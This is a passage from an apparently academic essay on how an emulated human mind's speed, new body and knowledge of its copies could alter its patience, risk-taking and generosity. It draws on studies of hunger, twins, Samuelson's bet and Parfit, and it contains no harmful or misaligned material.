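s × own rate per experienced year + hazard rate per calendar year

Dividing the hazard rate per calendar year by s, the emulation's speed relative to a human, gives the rate per experienced year. If the hazard rate is 2% per calendar year, an emulation running at ten times human speed would face a risk of only 0.2% per experienced year. It could be quite relaxed about waiting one experienced year but very reluctant to wait a calendar year, which it would experience as ten years. Testers would get misleading results if they didn't specify whether a delay was in experienced or calendar time.

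Running slowly would make an emulation look more patient. At half speed, a calendar year would feel like six months, and Ana's 30% would become 14%. An emulation running at slightly over half human speed would show the measured 15% even if its impatience per experienced year were the same as hers. This explains the drop from 30% to 15% far better than longer life does. Early emulations are also likely to run slowly, since existing simulations of human-brain size run far slower than real time.

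The explanation assumes that discounting follows experienced time, which nobody has been able to test. Some of Ana's reasons for wanting money early probably depend on calendar time instead. Her rent is due every month however fast her mind runs, and prices rise at the same pace for everyone. If those reasons account for most of her 30%, a slower emulation should give nearly the same answer as she did. The testers could find out by asking the same emulation the same question at two speeds, as long as it knew how fast it was running.

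If the testers confirmed that the emulation was running at ten times human speed, its 15% would be much more surprising, because it would imply a continuous rate of only 1.4% per experienced year, compared with Ana's 26.2%.

### People whose life expectancy changed

These calculations show what a consistent person ought to do. Disease and its treatment provide some evidence about whether real people respond to a new life expectancy.

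Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and shortens life. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started with the same risk, only some of whom had inherited the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The study estimated that a 10% longer life expectancy went with roughly 10% more college attendance, an elasticity of about 1.0.

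Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey's 2012 working paper gives an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college, a different outcome. By that estimate, differences in life expectancy would explain about 10% of the differences in college enrolment between countries. The direction of the effect, which is more certain than its size, supports Stigler and Becker's expectation that people invest more in skills when they have more years to use them.

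Huntington disease damages the brain, so some carriers in the study might have left education early because the disease had begun to affect their thinking, not because they expected a shorter life. It would be similarly hard to tell whether an emulation chose differently because it expected to live longer or because its brain model was faulty.

A study of HIV treatment in Malawi comes closer to separating the two. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler estimated the effects of treatment by using differences in when and where it became available. Where people could get treatment, they saved more and spent more on education. Another version of the paper reports that the effects were particularly strong among people who did not have HIV. Better health and less time spent caring for the sick did not explain the effects, but people had come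 to think they were less likely to die.

The people without HIV are the most useful comparison for an emulation, because the drugs did not affect their bodies or brains. Their behaviour changed along with their view of the future. The comparison is limited, though, because they still expected to age and the study measured saving and schooling rather than discount rates.

How much someone saves is a poor measure of their discount rate. Baranov and Kohler point out that a longer life could, in theory, raise or lower saving. People who expect more years of retirement need more savings, but people who expect more years of work can put off saving. An emulation that could work for centuries might save less than its original did, even if it cared more about the distant future.

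A longer future may also change whose company people want. In *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999), the psychologists Fung, Carstensen and Lutz asked people to choose whom to spend time with. Older people tended to choose someone they were already close to. When they imagined a call from their doctor about a medical advance that would let them live far longer than expected, their choices resembled those of younger people. In related work, younger people who imagined that they would soon move away chose close companions, as older people usually do.

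These futures were imagined, and a person might answer differently after actually gaining fifty years. Still, the effect would be easy to mistake for a copying error. An 80-year-old's emulation might spend more evenings with new acquaintances and fewer with its children, while still loving them as much as before.

### Would a person value the same things without an end in sight?

The calculations so far changed the survival odds and the clock but kept the utility function fixed. Some philosophers would object that what people value depends on having a limited time to live. If they are right, a very long life would change those values.

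Bernard Williams argues in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that a long enough life would become tedious. He discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir that has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses to take it again and dies. Williams distinguishes desires that depend on being alive anyway, such as wanting to avoid toothache, from "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to raise a child or finish a book might be examples. He argues that a person with a fixed character will eventually run out of categorical desires.

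Williams considers the reply that her character could change so that she found new things to want. He answers that it is then unclear why she should now look forward to that distant life, since it would not satisfy anything she currently cares about. An emulation's family faces a similar problem. An emulation of Ana might lose interest in everything if it never changed, but if it kept finding new interests, it might end up with few of Ana's.

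In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that people's values depend on the limits of their lives. People have to decide what matters most because they can't do everything, and they understand their lives through stages such as childhood and old age. Much of what they care about, including health, safety and avoiding loss, makes sense because they face danger and death. Scheffler doubts that beings who could never die would value things in anything like the way people do.

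John Martin Fischer disagrees that endless life must become boring. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), he accepts that people may not want to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can. But people return to good food, music, sex or prayer throughout their lives, and Fischer sees no reason why these should become boring if they are suitably spaced and mixed. He attributes Makropulos's boredom to something about her rather than to endless life in general.

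Fischer's argument about boredom is stronger than Williams's, at least as a guide to emulations. Williams's argument requires that people of every possible character would eventually run out of reasons to live, and the example of one woman in a play can't establish that. But nobody has lived for three hundred years, so Fischer's confidence also goes beyond the evidence. Ana might have become bored by 150 if she had lived that long, in which case a perfect copy of her would become bored too.

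Scheffler's argument applies less directly to an emulation, because it would not be immortal. With a hazard rate of 1% per calendar year, it would have only about a 5% chance of running for three hundred years. It could still lose its friends, its money and its existence. An emulation might lose its sense of urgency if it believed it would run forever, but it would have plenty of reason to keep that urgency if it understood that its operator could run out of money.

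An emulation running at ten times human speed would live through three hundred years in thirty calendar years, and at the same 1% hazard per calendar year it would have a 74% chance of surviving that long. The boredom Williams describes would take a long stretch of experience to develop, so it couldn't explain a choice the emulation made in its first week. The loss of urgency Scheffler describes might appear at once, because it would depend on what the emulation believed about its future. The testers could ask the emulation to imagine that it had only thirty years left. If Ana's old priorities returned, the testers would have reason to think that the expectation of a longer future had displaced them.

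## How would a different body change what a person wants?

Ana took her baseline tests in a body that grew hungry, tired and cold. Her emulation would have a simulated or robotic body that might never do so, or might do so at different times of day. A forecast of its choices therefore has to account for the body as well as the survival odds and the clock. Much of the evidence comes from studies of hunger, which researchers can safely induce in a laboratory and relieve with a meal.

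### How the body sets the value of a meal

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature. Each has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

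drive = (Σ |set point − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The constants n and m control how fast the drive grows with distance. With a single need, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the deficit. A meal that adds 4 units then has these values:

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Worth of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
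| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same rule produces all three rows. Someone who didn't know about the deficits would see one person who loves the meal, one who quite likes it and one who would rather go without. If Ana's emulation had a body that never used up energy, its brain would always receive the signal for no deficit, and it would turn down food that Ana would have crossed town for, even though its utility function would be the same as hers.

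Bodily needs also affect one another. Keramati and Gutkin make n greater than m and m greater than 1 to match how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need gives the same values as in the table. But if someone has a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 10, the meal is worth only about 35 to them, because thirst keeps the drive high whatever they eat. If an operator gave the emulation hunger but not thirst, it could therefore be keener on food than Ana would have been when she was just as hungry.

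Brains also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which researchers injected animals with alcohol every day, always after the same cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. When the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal.

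Ana's brain has learned over 45 years how her body responds to coffee, exercise and late nights, and the emulation would start with the same expectations. If its new body responded differently, it might at first correct for effects that never came. These mistakes should fade as it learned, just as the animals' warming response weakened after several sessions without alcohol. The round of testing that Linssen and Koene suggest straight after the upload would take place when the mistakes were at their worst.

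In the model, animals also have a reason to be impatient. An animal with a deficit of 10 could eat its fill at once, for a reward of 100. Or it could let the deficit grow to 20, for a penalty of 300, and then eat its fill, for a reward of 400. Both plans add up to 100, so an animal that valued later rewards as much as immediate ones would have no reason to eat at once, even though waiting might kill it. If it valued the later reward at only 90%, the second plan would be worth 60.

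An emulation without bodily needs would no longer have this reason to be impatient. But the model takes the discount rate as given, so it doesn't predict that a brain formed in a body with those needs would become more patient once emulated without them.

### Hunger and waiting

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people twice, once soon after a meal and once after a ten-hour fast. The participants, who were 22 years old on average, chose between smaller hypothetical rewards now and larger ones later. The table gives the median half-life of each reward, the delay at which it loses half its value. Cohen's d measures effect size in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

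| Reward | Half-life after eating | Half-life after fasting | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days | 1.30 |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days | 0.63 |
| Song downloads | 40 days | 12 days | 0.62 |

The chocolate result doesn't require any change in patience. A hungry student who expects to have eaten by next week has good reason to want a bar now, just as the meal in the earlier table was worth more at a larger deficit. In *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) make the more general point that going without something may change how much people value an outcome without changing how they discount delays.

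Hunger's effect on choices about songs is harder to explain this way, because songs don't relieve hunger. Skrynka and Vincent conclude that hunger's effect on choices about food extends to other rewards at about a quarter of the strength.

If they are right, hunger could explain Ana's result far better than her longer life expectancy does. Going by the median half-lives, fasting multiplied the discount rate for money by about 2.25. If Ana was hungry at every baseline session and her emulation never got hungry, an effect of that size would lower her rate from 30% to about 13%, close to the 15% the testers measured.

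A newer experiment casts doubt on the spillover. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people after an overnight fast, once after a large protein shake and once without one. The participants chose between tasty and healthy foods, between smaller book vouchers soon and larger ones later, and between money for themselves and money for a charity. The team preregistered its predictions and carried out some of the choices. Hungry participants chose tasty food more often but were not significantly more impatient or selfish.

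The experiment doesn't rule out that hunger also affected the voucher choices. The estimated effect of hunger was about as large for vouchers as for food (0.19 against 0.20 on the same scale), but less certain, and the food effect itself only just reached statistical significance. Still, hunger drew participants' gaze toward tasty food but not toward the earlier voucher, which is consistent with their choices.

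Other kinds of deprivation also have mixed effects. Downey and colleagues calculated effect sizes from 23 studies of people and animals that had gone without food, water, sleep or drugs. Only one of these studies, Skrynka and Vincent's, tested food deprivation in people. Hungry pigeons discounted delayed food at about the same rate as fed ones, and thirsty rats were slightly more patient about water than rats that had drunk. Going without sleep or nicotine made little difference in people. Opioid withdrawal had larger effects, but the participants in those studies only imagined being in withdrawal.

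Hunger clearly makes people want food sooner, but its effect on their patience about money is doubtful and probably smaller than Skrynka and Vincent found. Ana's testers can easily check for this effect by recording when she last ate and giving her the money test both fed and fasted. If her two scores are about the same, they can drop hunger as an explanation.

### Hunger and risk

Hunger can give an animal good reason to gamble. Suppose a bird needs ten seeds to survive the night. One patch always yields eight seeds, while another yields twelve half the time and nothing otherwise. The second patch yields fewer seeds on average, but it gives the bird its only chance of surviving. A bird that has already eaten enough has no such reason to take the risk.

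*Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2010) looked for something similar in people's choices about money. The team analysed the choices of 19 men, who each chose between 200 pairs of lotteries after a fast, just after a meal of 2,066 kilocalories and an hour after the meal. The men chose the riskier lottery 37.4% of the time when fasting and 2.8 percentage points more often just after eating. The team estimated that an even chance of winning £30 or nothing was worth a guaranteed £8.45 to a fasting man and £9.40 to one who had just eaten.

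So the meal at first made the men bolder, the opposite of what the bird example suggests. An hour later, the average difference was no longer significant, but men tended to have become more cautious if they had the largest drops in ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger. That result fits the theory, though it is based on only 18 men.

Other studies disagree about whether hunger makes people take more risks or fewer. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, found that people on average tolerated more risk with money as they got hungrier. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, participants who had fasted for 14 hours took fewer risks when the possible rewards were high and they had learned the odds by experience. Hunger did not change their choices when the experimenters told them the odds.

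In the most recent of these studies, *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026) offered 37 men a choice between a certain €20 and a stated chance of winning more, once after about eight and a half hours without food and once after normal eating. Fasting raised the men's hunger ratings and ghrelin levels, but the analysis gave moderate evidence that it did not change how often they gambled. In a second experiment, the team kept 40 men awake all night and again found no credible effect.

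Ana's bet also had stated odds, so a change in hunger probably doesn't explain why her emulation accepted it. The comparison is imperfect because Ana could lose 100, while none of Symmonds's or Geysen's bets could leave a participant poorer.

### Gut feelings

A new body might also change or leave out signals other than hunger, such as the racing heart or tight stomach a person may notice before taking a risk. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that such feelings help people decide. In his "somatic marker" hypothesis, the brain learns to link a kind of situation with a bodily reaction, which later steers the person toward or away from similar options. If he is right, an emulation whose simulated heart never raced might take risks that the original person would have avoided.

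The early evidence came from a card game in which some decks lose money in the long run. *Sweating the small stuff*, a meta-analysis of this research, recounts that healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to draw from a bad deck. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did not, and they played badly. But the damage may have harmed their judgement directly, and the missing sweat may have been a side effect.

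People with intact brains and reduced bodily feedback provide a better test. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, compared healthy people with patients whose spinal cord carried no signals past the sixth vertebra of the neck. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reached the conclusion in its title by studying patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control automatic responses such as heart rate and sweating.

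Emotion doesn't seem to require a moving face either. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, people with Möbius syndrome, who have paralysed faces, experience emotions normally. They are born with the condition, so the brain apparently doesn't need feedback from facial expressions even while it is learning to feel.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". That may be too strong for an emulation, because the patients with spinal cord injuries in these studies still received some signals from the body. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, describe the link between emotion and bodily arousal in such patients as only partly disrupted. The vagus nerve connects the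 internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. An emulation with a crude body model could lose all of these signals.

Damasio's own theory allows for some decisions without the body. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that once the brain has learned a link, it can often trigger the emotion directly, through what he calls the "as-if body loop". An emulation would inherit the links that Ana had already learned, so it might keep her old fears in a body that couldn't tremble. New links could be harder to form, so if the theory is right, the emulation should choose normally in familiar situations but do worse at learning to avoid a new danger.

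The studies suggest that signals of a bodily need matter most, mainly for choices about that need. Feedback from the face and from automatic responses such as a racing heart seems to matter less. But the fasts lasted less than a day, and the emulation might live in its body for decades, so small effects could build up by changing what it learns to enjoy.

### Does the body belong to the copy?

If a new body changes an emulation's choices, testers still have to decide whether to call the change an adjustment or a copying error. Suppose a company copies Ana's brain perfectly but gives her emulation the same standard body as every other emulation. By noon, Ana's body would have a food deficit of 10, while the standard body would have a deficit of only 4. Her usual lunch reduces the deficit by 4, and its value is the resulting drop in the square of the deficit. Lunch is therefore worth 64 to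 Ana (10² − 6²) but only 16 to her emulation (4² − 0²). A walk with a friend is worth 30 to both, so Ana would choose lunch and her emulation would choose the walk.

On one view, hormones and bodily feedback are part of the person. A perfect copy of Ana would then get hungry as fast as she did and choose lunch, so the standard body makes the emulation a less faithful copy. On the other view, the person is in the brain, and the body, like the weather, only supplies passing states. Ana's brain in the standard body would then count as a perfect copy and would still go for the walk, so the emulation's choice is just a response to its situation.

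The two views place the drop of 48 in the value of lunch in different brackets of the equation used earlier. If the body counts as part of the copy, O(new) is 64 and the whole drop is copying error. If the body counts as part of the situation, O(new) is 16 and the whole drop is an effect of the new situation.

| What the emulation lives with | What changes | If the body belongs to the copy | If only the brain does |
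|---|---|---|---|
| A body that gets hungry more slowly than Ana's | It skips lunch to see a friend | Fidelity loss | Situational response |
| A body without Ana's painful knee | It goes hiking every weekend | Fidelity loss | Situational response |
| A body that never tires | After a year, it has come to look down on people who rest | Fidelity loss | Acquired value change |
| A body that works just like Ana's, soon after a meal | It turns down food | Situational response | Situational response |

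In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn that a replica of a brain may behave in unintended ways if its makers get physical details wrong or if it receives different inputs. A wrong hormone level could be either. It is a wrong detail if the company promised to copy the gland that makes the hormone, and a different input if the company promised to copy only the brain.

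Researchers have not settled how much of a person to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation needs the whole body, but they say that a link to a body must carry hormones and other signalling molecules as well as light and sound. They regard which details are necessary as a strictly empirical question.

Experiments can show whether a hormone changes a person's choices, but not whether someone who chooses differently because of it is a worse copy of Ana. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, face a similar problem with consciousness. They require a simulation to preserve "the relevant agent-body-world boundary", but leave the question of which structures are relevant to theories of consciousness.

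People who think identity depends on the brain can argue that bodies go through large changes without anyone doubting who the person is. Fasting made the students in Skrynka and Vincent's study much more impatient for chocolate, but nobody would say they had become other people. Pregnancy, illness and old age change the body for much longer. By this reasoning, a family that recognised Ana after she lost a leg should be able to recognise her in a robot body.

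Those who include the body can reply that they would copy how it works, not its state at one moment. Ana has her own pattern of getting hungry and of responding hormonally to a meal. In Symmonds's study, the men with more leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body stores, became bolder after the meal than leaner men did. If that result holds, an emulation with an average body would react to meals like an average person. Linssen and Koene expect a faithful emulation to keep the original's dyslexia, and a slow metabolism or a nervous stomach may be just as much a part of someone.

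Both views have problems when the body doesn't suit the brain. Suppose Ana's brain treats a leptin level of 12 as normal, but the standard body never produces more than 8. The emulated brain would register a deficit of 4 that no meal could remove. If only the brain counts, this deficit is classed as a passing state, even though it would be permanent. If every detail of the body counts, curing Ana's painful knee would make the emulation a worse copy of her, but few patients would keep the pain for that reason.

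A reasonable compromise is to compare the signals reaching the emulated brain with the range Ana's original brain received. A signal within that range is part of the situation, even if it comes from an unfamiliar body. A signal that stays outside the range is a copying error, unless Ana asked for the change before the scan. Under this rule, the leptin problem is an error, but the missing pain is not if her knee also had days without pain.

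The compromise needs measurements that no scan of a preserved brain can supply. Before Ana dies, someone would have to record her hormone levels when she is fed, fasted, rested and tired, and how fast each level changes. Without these measurements, the company can't claim to have copied her body, however well it has copied her brain.

The testers should write down whichever boundary they choose before the emulation runs, and list the bodily signals that fall inside it. Otherwise the company could blame every unwelcome difference on the new body, and a relative who wanted the emulation declared a failure could call the same differences copying errors. The testers should also fix the body model's settings in advance, because adjusting them until the emulation's choices matched Ana's baseline could hide a faulty model of her brain.

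## How would knowing about copies change risk-taking and dealings with others?

Ana's emulation knows that it has a copy and that the company could make a hundred more. This knowledge could change how it bets and shares coins, even if its money, body and life expectancy were the same as Ana's. It might help explain why the emulation accepted the bet and gave its copy six coins.

### Sharing a bet

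Suppose 100 copies of Ana each have 100 to spare. Each takes her bet on a separate coin, and they agree to split the total gain or loss equally. The group's expected gain is 5,000, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 1,500. The group loses money only if it wins 33 or fewer of the 100 bets, which has a chance of about 0.04%.

Sharing doesn't reduce the risk if all 100 copies bet on the same coin flip. Together they either win 20,000 or lose 10,000, and the chance of a loss is still one half.

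The table shows the utility of each arrangement for a single copy with Ana's square-root utility function. The copy's average gain is 50 in every row, and refusing the bet has a utility of 10.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of one copy's share | Chance of a loss | Expected utility of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy bets alone | 150 | 50% | 8.7 |
| Two copies share, with separate coins | 106 | 25% | 10.5 |
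| 100 copies share, with separate coins | 15 | 0.04% | 12.2 |
| 100 copies share, with one coin | 150 | 50% | 8.7 |

Sharing the result with one partner is enough to make the bet worth taking. Ana's emulation could therefore have accepted with only 100 to spare if it expected to share the result with the second emulation. The earlier explanation was that it had 400 to spare. The testers could distinguish between these explanations by offering the bet again and forbidding sharing. The emulation should still accept if it has 400 to spare, but refuse if it has only 100.

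Ana could have shared the bet with a friend before the scan, so the arithmetic doesn't depend on having copies. Copies might find it easier to agree terms, because they would want much the same thing. But they would also think alike. If they chose their own investments, they might all buy the same shares or fall for the same fraud. When the results of any two copies have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of each share among n copies is:

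150 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the copies' results have a correlation of 0.2, 100 copies reduce the standard deviation to about 68, compared with 15 if the results are independent. Adding more copies could not bring it below 67.

The copies also need money of their own. If 100 of them had to divide Ana's original 100, they could afford only one bet between them. Like Ana, each would be risking everything it had for an even chance of tripling it, and would refuse for the same reason.

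### Why a hundred bets may be no better than one

In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering Ana's exact bet to some colleagues at lunch. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. He was relying on the law of large numbers, which made it almost certain that he would come out ahead.

Samuelson replied that this was a mistake. Someone who has made 99 bets, and would refuse another whatever they had won or lost so far, would do better to stop at 99. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. A small chance of loss isn't enough reason to accept all 100 bets, because losing every one would cost $10,000.

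The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Ana doesn't meet the second condition. With her utility function, she refuses when she has 100 to spare but accepts when she has more than 112.5, and a single win would take her to 300. Samuelson concedes in a footnote that someone like her might accept a long series.

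Economists still disagree about how much that concession matters. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is common and consistent with expected utility theory. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replies that it is not common among people who become less cautious as they get richer, as economists usually assume people do. The wealth these people need to accept a series generally rises with the number of bets. In one of Whelan's examples, a person more cautious than Ana needs wealth of 401 to accept her bet once and 1,103 to accept it eleven times, while Ana could not cover even two losses.

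Each of the 100 copies who share their results holds a hundredth of 100 different bets, whereas Samuelson's colleague wanted to hold all 100 in full. Samuelson draws the same distinction for insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its possible losses, and each of the company's owners becomes safer only if the risk is also spread over more owners. He says his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2.

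So the existence of copies can justify sharing a bet, but it gives an emulation no reason to take 100 full-sized bets by itself. If Ana's emulation wanted to take them and pointed out how unlikely it was to lose, the testers should ask what other bets it would accept. Samuelson considers the rule of always choosing the option that is more likely to leave you better off. Anyone who followed it would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also make a person prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

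### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Sharing works only if the winners pay. When two copies share and only one wins, the winner has to hand over 150 of its 200 to leave each 50 ahead. Without a contract, each copy might promise to pay and then keep the money. By Ana's utility function, the arrangement is worth 10.5 to each copy if both keep their promises and 8.7 if neither does. If only one keeps its promise, the arrangement is worth 7.4 to that copy and 11.7 to the one that cheats.

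This is a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two people who each rationally pursue their own interest may both end up worse off than if neither had. The usual names for the choices are "cooperate" and "defect". With simpler numbers, Ana's emulation would receive:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
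| Ana's emulation cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ana's emulation defects | 5 | 1 |

Between strangers who play once, the argument for defecting is simple. Defecting pays 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But a copy's choice will probably match the emulation's own, since both have the same memories and habits of thought. If q is the chance that they match, the expected payoffs are:

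cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q, the probability that the copies make the same choice, is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If they match 95% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 1.2. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome.

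Causal decision theorists accept the 95% figure but still defect, because they think a person should consider only what an act would cause, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Similarly, carrying an umbrella is evidence of rain, but leaving it at home doesn't prevent rain. Whether or not the copy cooperates, the emulation gets more by defecting. If the copy has a fixed probability p of cooperating, defecting yields 1 + p more on average than cooperating, which is always positive.

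The evidentialist can answer that copies who defect nearly always leave with 1, while copies who cooperate nearly always leave with 3. The causal theorist can answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners and would each have done even better by defecting. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it. Both sides can agree on the payoffs and on how often copies match, so two people with the same values and factual beliefs could make opposite choices, each supported by a serious theory of rationality.

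Testers therefore can't treat either choice as a sign of a copying error unless they know how Ana reasoned. Before the scan, they could explain the game to her and ask what she would do against an exact duplicate, and why. If she gave the causal argument and her emulation later gave the evidential one, testers would need to explain the difference, even though neither position is a mistake. The emulation might have changed its mind after living with a copy, or the copying might have altered how it reasons.

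Copies would become less likely to make the same choice as their lives diverged. Two emulations that woke this morning might match almost every time, but after ten years in different jobs they might match less than 71% of the time. An evidentialist would then switch from cooperating to defecting without any change in values.

An emulation that cares about its copy may cooperate even without expecting the copy to think the same way. Suppose it values each unit the copy receives at a fraction w of a unit it receives itself. If w is more than two-thirds, cooperating is better whatever the copy does. Even a causal decision theorist would then cooperate, so we can't tell from a cooperative choice alone whether an emulation cares about its copy or expects it to think the same way.

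### What twins do

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that researchers can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. The results supported the prediction that closer genetic relatives would cooperate more, with identical pairs cooperating more often and more consistently than fraternal pairs.

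The twins might have cooperated because they cared about each other or because they expected to make the same choice. Other experiments give better evidence about how often twins' choices match. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions without conferring, sometimes individually and sometimes while trying to match their sibling's answers. Overall, identical twins agreed more often than fraternal twins or unrelated children of the same age being raised as siblings.

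Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports a similar result for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The smallest offer one identical twin would accept helped the researchers predict the other twin's minimum, but this did not work for fraternal twins.

But similarity can cause conflict. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 55 pairs of twins in Singapore, aged 7 to 9, pull an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, fraternal pairs competed more than identical pairs, as expected. When success always rewarded both children, identical pairs were markedly more competitive, because they fought over who got to use which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may have no settled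 order of dominance.

Two copies of Ana could have a much harder version of that quarrel. They would easily share her money if there was enough of it, but only one of them could live in her flat or sit next to her sister at a wedding, and both would remember the flat and the sister as their own.

Twins are only a rough guide to how strongly copies would match or care about each other. Identical twins have separate memories and have spent years learning to be different from each other. Copies would share 45 years of memories, so they might match more closely at first. But most twins in these studies grew up together, while two emulations would be meeting for the first time, so they may not feel the same affection for each other even though they remember the same childhood.

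### Is a gift to a copy a gift to oneself?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who divides into two people, each with the original's memories and character. If only one of them had existed, most people who think survival depends on psychology would say that the original had survived. With two, the original can't be both, since they are different people, and there is no reason to pick one. Yet the original's relation to each is as good as it would have been to a sole survivor, so the division hardly seems as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the right kind of psychological connection, which can hold with two people even though identity cannot.

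Not everyone accepts this. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, grants that Parfit may be right on present knowledge but warns that future discoveries could change people's minds. Before anyone knew about genetics, being a child's father might have seemed to consist only of acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people now care about. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for future revival, and even they disagreed about whether emulation could count as genuine revival.

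If Parfit is right, Ana had reason before the scan to care about both emulations in much the way she cared about her own future. That doesn't give the emulations the same reason to care about each other. They share Ana's past, but neither will become the other or remember what the other does next. An emulation that expects to branch tomorrow can save money for both branches out of ordinary prudence. After it branches, any money one branch gives the other is a loss to the giver.

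People who imagine being divided seem to identify with whoever keeps their memories and character. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked 704 Americans to imagine a space-travel accident that would split them into two people. For example, one might get their memories and the other their body, and each would get the missing attributes from a random stranger. Before the split, participants had to divide $100,000 in compensation between the two.

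Participants gave more money to a successor who would have their memories or their personality. Whether a successor would inherit their body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. An equal division was the most common answer, and more than half divided the money roughly equally when memory and personality went to different people. Some said they were trying to be fair, so an equal division didn't always mean that they identified with both successors. The money was imaginary, and neither successor was a complete copy.

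Many participants in Woike and colleagues' experiments thought that both successors would be the original person. Woike and colleagues also describe a study by Weaver and Turri in which a faulty transporter duplicates a traveller, and participants judged that one person was now in two places. Philosophers regard this as a contradiction, since the two successors are not the same person as each other. But the belief may help predict choices even if it is incoherent. If Ana believed that every copy of her would be her, her emulation might see the six coins as money it had moved from one pocket to another.

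Six coins are still slightly too many for that explanation. An emulation that cared equally about itself and the copy would give five if the two were equally well off. It would give six if the copy had started with two coins fewer, because both would then finish with the same amount. Testers should find out what the copy already has before interpreting the sixth coin, and ask whether the emulation expects a favour in return or wants to keep the copy running as a backup.

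Kinship could also explain the gift. To check, the testers could have asked Ana before the scan to divide ten coins with her sister. If Ana gave her sister six, an emulation that gave a copy six would be treating it as family, which requires no new value. Kinship would be a poor explanation if Ana gave her sister only two.

The emulation might instead have become more generous to everyone, with or without a copying error. The unchanged gift of three coins to a stranger counts against this, because a general rise in generosity should have raised both gifts unless some other change lowered the stranger's. A copying error could also have strengthened only Ana's attachment to people who resemble her. In that case, her emulation should also give more to her sister than Ana did.

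An altruist would have to decide how much a copy's happiness adds to the world. Kent asks whether running the same life N times is N times as valuable as running it once, or no more valuable. He imagines emulations sealed off from the outside world, so that every run is exactly the same. Someone who thought repetition added nothing would have little reason to pay for a second identical run. This argument against paying would weaken as soon as the copies had different experiences, as Ana's two emulations would on the first day.

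### Not knowing which copy you are

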